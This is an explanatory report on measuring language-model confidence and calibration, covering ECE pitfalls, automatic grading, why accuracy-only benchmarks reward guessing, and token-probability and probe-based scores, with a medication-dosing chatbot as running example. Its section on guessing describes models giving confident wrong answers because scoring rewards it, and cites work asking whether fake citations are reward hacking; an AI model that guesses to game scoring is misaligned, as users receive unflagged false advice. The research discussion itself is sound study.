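Like the constant 0.6 described earlier, a score of 0.70 on every answer would give the chatbot an ECE of zero. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) shows why readers may not notice. Replacing every confidence score with the model's average accuracy does not change the answers, so a paper that reports only accuracy and ECE would show the same accuracy and a much better ECE. According to that analysis, accuracy and ECE are often the main or only metrics in the body of a paper.

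Even a forecaster who reports the true probability for each case shows some calibration error in a finite test, because outcomes vary by chance. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that always predicting the average outcome gives a lower error than reporting the true probabilities on every calibration measure known before the one it introduces.

In practice, a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores give users little basis for deciding which answers to reject. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) studied question-answering models after temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Average confidence moved close to accuracy and ECE fell, but every score now lay between 0.1 and 0.5. The same problem arises with highly accurate models. A model that is right 98% of the time and always reports complete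 certainty has an ECE of only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) calls such values deceptively low.

### Bins and small samples

ECE is usually too high in small tests. If the true accuracy in a bin of 20 answers is 80%, the observed accuracy will differ from it by about 7 percentage points on average, just by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's difference, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With 200 questions in ten such bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 questions, it would be about 0.02.

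Even if the chatbot's scores in the ten-question example were exactly right, so that answers scored 0.95 had a 95% chance of being correct and so on, its expected ECE on this test would be 0.16. The measured ECE is lower, at 0.12, so the table gives no good evidence that the chatbot is miscalibrated.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the bias in ECE by simulating a million samples of 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model whose scores resembled those of an image classifier. With 15 bins of equal width, ECE was systematically well above the true value of zero. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, which makes a good model look as though it needs correcting. It also affected the choice of correction. Across ten image classifiers, selecting by ordinary ECE found the best recalibration method three times,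 while selecting by a less biased version found it seven times.

Binning can also hide calibration error, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin offset each other. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, apart from sampling error, binning can make the measured error lower than the true error but never higher. In their test of an image classifier, the error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but using more bins showed it was at least twice that. In a small test, it's hard to know whether chance raises ECE more than binning lowers it.

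Current language models report very few distinct confidence values, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move a large share of the answers into another bin. In Dai and Wang's test, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's responses. For the same set of answers and confidence scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with 20, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

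Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers and estimators that subtract the expected effect of chance. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits the relation between confidence and accuracy on one part of the data and measures the error on another, so a badly fitted relation can only lower the estimate. Any of these is better than the default, but none can make a test with 50 questions reliable.

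### Averages, subgroups and rare disasters

Suppose a chatbot assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each of 100 answers about adult doses and 100 about children's doses. It gets 95 of the adult answers right and 65 of the children's. Overall accuracy is 80%, so ECE is zero, but a parent who reads 0.80 as an 80% chance of a correct answer faces a 35% risk of a wrong dose. Only separate figures for each group would reveal this difference. Calibration can also vary widely between medical specialties, so they need separate figures too.

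For multiple-choice questions and diagnoses, evaluators often check only the probability of the model's top answer, which can miss errors in other probabilities that matter. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. A doctor may need to act on the 10% chance of cancer, but checking the 50% doesn't show whether the 10% is right. Kumar and colleagues' marginal calibration error covers the probability of every possible outcome and lets evaluators give some outcomes more weight.

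The standard measures also do not account for how much harm an error does. Suppose the chatbot's wrong answer at 0.95 permits a fatal overdose, and each of the other two wrong answers does one hundredth as much harm. If a minor error counts as 1 unit of harm, the average harm per answer given is 10.2 with no threshold, 12.6 with a threshold of 0.70 and 25 with one of 0.90. The average rises because the thresholds remove answers that do little or no harm and keep the overdose. If the overdose had been the wrong answer at 0.60, a threshold of 0.70 would have cut the average to 0.25. ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and selective risk are the same in both cases.

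Evaluators can give severe errors more weight than minor ones. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any measure of loss, but notes that researchers typically count each error as 1. To use weighted risk, evaluators have to agree on the weights and observe enough severe errors to measure how often they occur. If a system makes no fatal errors on 300 questions, its true rate of fatal errors could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That result is of little use to a service that answers a million dosing questions a year, because a 1% rate would mean 10,000 fatal errors.

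### Who marks the answers

All of these measures require deciding which answers are correct. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, but correct advice can be worded in many ways. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 (91%) relied on automatic judges. Only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against human markers. The judge is usually another language model or a formula that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

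Random marking errors do limited damage to comparisons. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a judge that reverses each mark with probability e:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

If half the answers are correct and one in ten answers is marked wrongly, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.60 as 0.58, so the better method still scores higher.

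Grading errors that depend on the answer are more harmful, and answer length is their best-documented cause. Suppose the reference answer is "4,000 mg" and the model replies, "The general daily maximum for adults is 4,000 mg in 24 hours." ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap formula, penalises the extra words and puts this correct reply below the usual cut-off of 0.5. A confidence score based on the probability of the whole sequence also falls as the reply gets longer. The low confidence is then counted as detecting an error, even though the reply was correct.

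Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested how the way answers are marked affects the ranking of uncertainty estimation methods. They compared eight methods across four models, four datasets and seven ways of marking answers. Changing the marking alone was enough to change the methods' ranking. Estimating uncertainty from just the number of words or characters in an answer was competitive with real methods under word-overlap marking, but came last when language models did the marking. The language-model judges agreed best with human annotators, who marked 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, provided they are checked against human marking for each new task. They also warn against using one model both to mark answers and to supply the confidence scores, since its mistakes in the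 two roles may coincide.

Researchers can exploit disagreement between marking rules to make a method look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the marking rule most favorable to each method. This raised the share of datasets on which perplexity, a confidence measure based on average token probability, ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 44.4%. For answer length, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. They recommend averaging results over several judges and prompts, and found that using four judges roughly halved the spread of the estimates.

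An automatic judge that marks answers fairly accurately can still distort comparisons between confidence methods. Ilia and Aziz collected human marks for answers by four small models to short factual questions, then compared seven confidence methods under human and automatic marking. Automatic marking lowered scores most for the methods that were best under human marking, and often raised scores for the worst. For one model, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human marking and an average of 0.81 under the better automatic judges. Judges with nearly the same accuracy sometimes ranked the methods differently, so evaluators should check both a judge's accuracy and whether its ranking agrees with the one from human marks. The study had only about 100 human-marked answers for each combination of model and dataset, so its figures are rough.

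Long answers are harder to score than short ones because they can mix correct and incorrect statements. A reply about a missed dose may contain six correct statements and one dangerous one, which a single right-or-wrong score would not show. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that existing measures miss much of the meaning of longer answers. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal to use graded scores instead. These suit essays better than dosing advice, since a mostly correct reply about a dose can still poison someone.

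### What a high-stakes evaluation should report

The evaluator should fix the threshold before the test and report the results at that threshold in counts as well as percentages. If a dosing chatbot gives 100 answers above its threshold and five are wrong, the selective risk is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from under 2% to about 11%. An operator who promised at most 5% can't yet claim to have met that limit. The evaluator should also report coverage and abstention recall, to show how much advice the system withheld and how many errors still reached users.

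Calibration and discrimination need separate metrics. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark on high-stakes subjects, reports both to give a balanced picture, especially when the numbers of correct and wrong answers differ. Evaluations should report an ECE with its binning method, the number of questions, and the value a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test of the same size. They should also report the score of a constant forecast alongside any Brier score.

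Evaluators should decide in advance which groups could face different risks, such as children and people with kidney disease, and include enough questions about each group to report its results separately. Severe errors are too few for a useful average, so evaluators should describe each one and state the system's confidence in that answer. Pharmacists or doctors should grade a random sample of all the answers, including the confident ones, because an automatic judge's mistakes could hide confident errors, which no abstention threshold catches.

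Finally, the report should score the system using the operator's own ratio of penalty for a wrong answer to reward for a correct one, and compare it with a system that always abstains. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and an abstention scores 0, the ten-question chatbot scores −20 with no threshold, −12 with a threshold of 0.70 and −6 with a threshold of 0.90, all below the 0 scored by always abstaining.

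## Why language models guess instead of declining

Most leaderboards count only correct answers, so a chatbot can rank first even if it would score worse than one that always abstains when wrong answers lose points. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is responsible for much of the guessing that survives in finished models. They argue that the guessing originates in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A revised version of their argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Three of the four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

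### Errors that begin in pretraining

A base model, meaning a model that has had only pretraining, is a probability distribution over texts. Producing only valid text is harder than recognising it, and Kalai and colleagues turn that intuition into a theorem. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, then define a classification test. Half of the test examples come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier, by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

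error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would fit the training text better. When both terms are near zero, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies.

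The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test. An error that the classifier accepts has a 1/(2|E|) chance of being the test example, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. The classifier can also reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is zero, texts below the cut-off make up the same share of the model's output as of the training text. There are few valid texts, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for only a little of that share of the output and errors make up the rest.

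Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

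Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can recognize invalid spellings and rarely misspells a word. Other errors arise because a model represents the problem badly. For example, models process tokens rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

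### Facts seen only once

How often a base model will have to guess a fact such as a birthday depends on how many such facts its training text left out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of gap from the data already collected. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, then about 20% of further sightings should be of species not yet on the list.

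Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied the estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the later work extends it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors need not be about the facts that appeared once, since a model could memorise those, but the number of such facts indicates how many others are missing from the text.

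The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else. The third term matters unless N is very large. With s at 20% and δ at zero, a million birthday examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while 100 million guarantee 18%. No proof could raise the guarantee much above s, because Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely higher than that. It memorises every fact in the training text, and for the rest it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

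By this reasoning, a base model should rarely get the daily limit for paracetamol wrong, since countless pages repeat it. It should do much worse on interactions between rarely prescribed drugs, many of which its training text may never mention. But the theorem assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, like a birthday. Drug facts are not, so a model might infer an interaction from similar drugs and make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also assume error-free training text and questions that resemble it, and expect more errors where those assumptions fail.

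Facts seen only once in training do not account for every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would. They also cite a study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between facts seen once and hallucination.

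### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

The theorem needs δ to be small, and δ compares how often the model and its training text produce certain texts. Good calibration causes errors only in this sense, not in the sense defined earlier, which compares a confidence score with how often answers are correct.

The model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a δ of zero, but any date it generates will almost certainly be wrong. If a system used that probability as a confidence score, the date would score 0.3%. That score is also calibrated, because 0.3% of such guesses are correct, and a system with any reasonable threshold would withhold the answer. The user gets a wrong date only because the system gives one however low its probability is.

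A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ. If 70% of the training examples about birthdays give a date and the other 30% say that the date is unknown, such a model has a δ of 0.7. Training a model to decline more often than its training text does must therefore worsen its calibration as measured by δ, though its confidence scores can stay accurate or improve. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of language.

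### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and make fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading works against the effort to reduce false statements. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, which is never less than the zero for abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. If a model has a search engine, guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

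The preprint reviews ten influential benchmarks chosen from mid-2025 leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, replies that don't help the user, which could include "I don't know", score 3 or 4, while fair replies that contain factual errors score 5 or 6. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers and telling candidates so in advance.

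Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, designs and algorithms, so even a small advantage for guessing can influence the finished model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post about the preprint, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On this test, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Their scores per 100 questions depend on the penalty for a wrong answer.

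| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. At a penalty of 1 point, its score is still below zero because only 46% of the answers it gives are correct, and it would need 50% to break even.

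GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy when both were told never to abstain, so better knowledge does not explain o4-mini's original lead. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on the same questions, first without mentioning scoring and then with that instruction. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. When it could abstain, 43% of its answers were correct. Of the additional answers it gave when told to always answer, only about 9% were correct, assuming that its other answers stayed much the same. It had therefore been declining questions it would mostly have got wrong, which does not improve an accuracy score.

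*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) re-scores SimpleQA results for older models and finds the same reversal. GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy, at 38.2%, but sixth at a penalty of 1, below Claude 3 Haiku, which got 5.1% of the questions right and declined three quarters of them. Always abstaining scores higher than every model in the comparison at penalties of 1 and 2.

### Stating the penalty in the question

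Hallucination benchmarks already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help while the best-known tests reward guessing. They want those tests to use an open rubric, which means including the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in each question. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model that abstains more often than others will score better when the penalty is high and worse when it is low. If the question includes the penalty, one model can adjust how readily it abstains and do best at every penalty level.

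A February 2026 experiment gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with prompts that offered partial credit for abstaining. The credit levels were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 3, for example, the prompt stated that an abstention would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, and instructed the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%.

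The experiment tests whether each scoring system would encourage a developer to adopt a simple way of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table shows each model's average score per question without and with this check.

| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | Penalty of 0 stated | Penalty of 1 stated |
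|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check reduces errors but lowers every model's score, so a developer who wants to rank higher on a leaderboard would leave it out. With the penalty stated, the check raises every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. The improvement at a stated penalty of 0 is partly due to the design, because at that penalty the check picks the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

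Stating the rule also changed what the models did without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. They still abstained too little to avoid the negative scores mentioned earlier at penalties of 3 and 9. When the prompt told them to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, fewer than 90% of their answers were correct.

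The experiment used finished models with default settings and did not retrain any of them under the new rules. The results support the claim that accuracy scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but they don't show how much less a model would guess if developers optimised it for those rules.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so the operator would have to put the threshold in the instructions that accompany every conversation, and the model would have to follow them.

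In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested that on 12 versions of four small open models, using the same wording as Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference to abstention with that line, and reduced it by 5.5 percentage points without it. Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but their choices still barely depended on the threshold.

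Small models may simply be worse at adjusting to a stated penalty, but large models may struggle with it too. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, describe frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when a prompt states the penalty for errors, and they apply penalties during training instead. Moon also cites *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), in which abstention barely changed as the stated penalty changed. The four models in the *Nature* experiment did respond, so the effect of stating a penalty seems to depend on the model and the wording.

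Open rubrics are still useful because they can expose a model's failure to adjust to the stated threshold. But an operator can't make a dosing chatbot cautious just by writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" into its instructions. A high abstention rate is also weak evidence that a model's decisions depend on the stakes. To test that, an evaluator has to change the threshold and see whether the decisions change with it.

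### Incentives or architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation from grading altogether. They argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer must always produce a next token, and its probabilities reflect patterns in text, not whether a statement is true. In their view, better grading could therefore change the style of a model's answers but could not teach it when to abstain. Their remedy is an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

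A transformer always has to write something, but it can write "I don't know." Abstaining helps when the model does it on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and GPT-5-mini abstained on such questions far more often than chance would predict. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside the model can guide abstention. Checking answers against an external database is a good idea where a reliable one exists, as it does for the doses on medicine labels, but many questions about symptoms or legal disputes have no such database.

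The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Both expect a base model to produce falsehoods, and the theorem of Kalai and colleagues applies to any network design. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two views. In its account, fundamental limits and flawed data set a minimum rate of hallucination, and grading raises the rate further.

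Nobody has settled how much each cause contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing but do not separate them empirically. A developer could do so by training two copies of a model identically except for penalizing wrong answers in one, then comparing how often each guesses. The SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini is suggestive, but the models differ in much more than how their developers scored them.

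### Correct, wrong or abstained

Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained ignores how much harm each error does. It also has no obvious place for a reply that hedges, gives only the high-confidence part of an answer or asks a question. Kalai and colleagues call the scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than using only correct and wrong.

Their framework also excludes questions whose correct answer depends on something the user hasn't said, such as the paracetamol question. An open rubric would at least stop penalizing a model for declining to guess, but it would give "I don't know" the same score as asking for the time of the first dose, even though asking is much more useful.

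At least one laboratory has begun to change its scoring. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. They consider the net score arguably better than plain accuracy but unsuitable as a universal rule, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A model tuned to the net score would still answer a dosing question at 51% confidence.

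## Confidence from token probabilities and internal activations

A rule such as "answer only above 90%" requires a confidence score to compare with 90%. As a model writes an answer, it calculates a probability for each token, along with thousands of internal values. Reading these takes almost no extra computation, less than any other way of getting a score.

### Scoring a whole reply

Software usually adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product for a long reply soon becomes too small to store accurately. The sum is the sequence log-probability. It is −1.05 for a reply of ten tokens at 0.9 each and −2.11 for one of twenty. Length normalisation removes this penalty on longer replies by dividing the sum by the number of tokens T before converting it back into a probability:

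normalised score = P(s | x)^(1/T)

This gives 0.9 for both replies. Perplexity is 1 divided by this score.

Averaging can hide one improbable token among many probable ones, which matters when that token is a dose. Suppose a ten-token reply states a daily limit. Nine tokens are ordinary words with a probability of 0.99 each, and the tenth, the number of milligrams, has a probability of 0.40. The normalised score is still 0.90. Liu and colleagues describe two alternatives. One uses only the least probable token, which would flag the doubtful number but also any harmless, unusual word. The other gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the reply.

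Under either alternative, probability is still split between wordings of the same answer. Suppose an adult asks whether 1,000 mg of paracetamol is within the usual single-dose limit, which it is. The model gives "Yes, you can" a probability of 0.33, "Yes, that's fine" 0.31 and "No" 0.36. The two correct replies add up to 0.64, but the most probable single reply is the wrong one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A system could add up the probabilities of all the wordings if it had a complete list, but for most questions no such list exists.

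### Scoring a single letter

Multiple-choice questions avoid the split because each answer is one letter. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The system takes the logits z for the option letters and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(A) = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B) + e^z(C) + e^z(D))

The confidence score is the probability of the chosen letter.

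In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested the calibration of token probabilities in base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including logic problems that they often got wrong. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. The prompt had to list the answer options, because otherwise the models would have split their probability between different wordings of the same answer.

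Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose it too rarely. A model given a list of specific answers only has to compare them. Patients ask questions without listing possible answers, and a list written by a developer may omit the right one.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also found a way to score answers to open questions using the probability of a single letter. The model first answers in its own words. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and labels the answer (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "A" is called P(True). In the paracetamol example, the model would judge whether "Yes, you can" is true, so probability would no longer be split among different ways of saying yes. The method needs a second pass through the model, but that pass generates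 only one token.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and worked maths solutions than for short answers.

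A model that judges its own answer may repeat the mistake that produced it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

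### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answer letters on the same subset of MMLU questions before and after post-training. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning reward different probabilities. Suppose option A is right 60% of the time on some type of question and option B is right 40% of the time. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving A a probability of 0.6. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model when the answer it produces is correct. If the model produces A 60% of the time and B 40%, it earns the reward in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. If it always produces A, it earns the reward in 60%. Reinforcement learning therefore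 pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though A is correct only 60% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation in more than 650 combinations of model, test and answer style. They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the same meaning, which takes many passes instead of one. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies both learned from the logarithmic score. They were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO also had the worst calibration among the methods plotted in *Restoring Calibration for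 Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

The evidence on model size is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models had better-calibrated letter probabilities, but Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration even in base models with under a billion parameters. The results may differ because the two studies measured confidence in different ways.

Anyone who buys a current model will probably have to measure its calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe their review as illustrative and say it may have missed isolated cases.

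### Temperature and Platt scaling

An operator with access to the logits can correct overconfidence without retraining the model by using temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number τ before converting the logits into probabilities. If "yes" has a logit of 3 and "no" a logit of 0, "yes" has a probability of 0.95 before scaling. With τ = 2.5, its logit becomes 1.2 and its probability falls to 0.77. A τ below 1 would raise the probability.

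To choose τ, the operator runs the model on a calibration set, tries different values, and keeps the one that gives the correct options the highest average log probability. The operator then applies that τ to every new question. Changing τ doesn't change which option is most probable, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

Platt scaling works on any confidence score, including P(True), and fits two numbers instead of one:

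new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Here s is the old score, often converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The operator marks each answer in the calibration set right or wrong and picks the a and b that best predict those marks. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.76 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.48. Temperature scaling could not lower the second score below 0.50, because with only two options it always leaves the chosen one with at least 50%, even if such answers are usually wrong.

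Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order as long as a is positive, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. A threshold of 0.95 on the old scores withholds the same answers as one of 0.76 on the new ones. Rescaling does let an operator compare the scores directly with a threshold worked out from the harm of an error.

Temperature scaling also preserves the order of scores across questions when every question has two options. With more options, it preserves the order of options within a question but can change the order between questions. Suppose the model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.60 and splits the rest equally among three alternatives. On another question, it gives its answer 0.58 and nearly all the rest to one alternative. With τ = 2, the first score drops to 0.41 and the second only to 0.54. Such reversals can raise or lower AUROC, but τ is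 chosen to correct the size of the scores, not their order.

The main weakness of temperature scaling is that a temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four small open models chosen for their poor calibration. The table shows the ECE on multiple-choice questions, including some from medical exams.

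| Model | No scaling | τ fitted on a different kind of question | τ fitted on matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The last column comes from a separate, smaller test, so small differences mean little. But two of the models did worse with a poorly matched τ than with no scaling. Kadavath and colleagues got better results with a model trained by reinforcement learning, where τ = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three tests. A dosing service should still fit its τ on questions like those its users ask, since exam questions tend to be tidier.

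Jin and colleagues propose retraining the model to spread its probabilities more evenly. On the mismatched test, retraining gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for three of the four models, but Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. On matching questions, temperature scaling did better for all four. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained version of a model to recalibrate the post-trained one without changing the weights. It also warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that can still be wrong.

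### Probes on hidden activations

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands, called hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is correct. To build one, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, marks each reply as correct or incorrect, and saves the activations at a fixed point, such as the last token of the question. The simplest probe has the same form as Platt scaling, but gives a separate weight to each activation instead of using one score. This can improve the ranking of answers because the activations may contain information that the token probabilities do not.

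To train a probe, the developer needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models, and enough marked answers to fit the probe's weights. The probe also learns any errors in the marking. An update to the model changes the activations, so the developer has to retrain the probe.

Kadavath and colleagues tested a method similar to a probe for estimating P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, the share that were correct. A system can use this score to abstain before it writes anything. The training also adjusted the whole model's weights, so the results may not apply to a small classifier attached to an unchanged model. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

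| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
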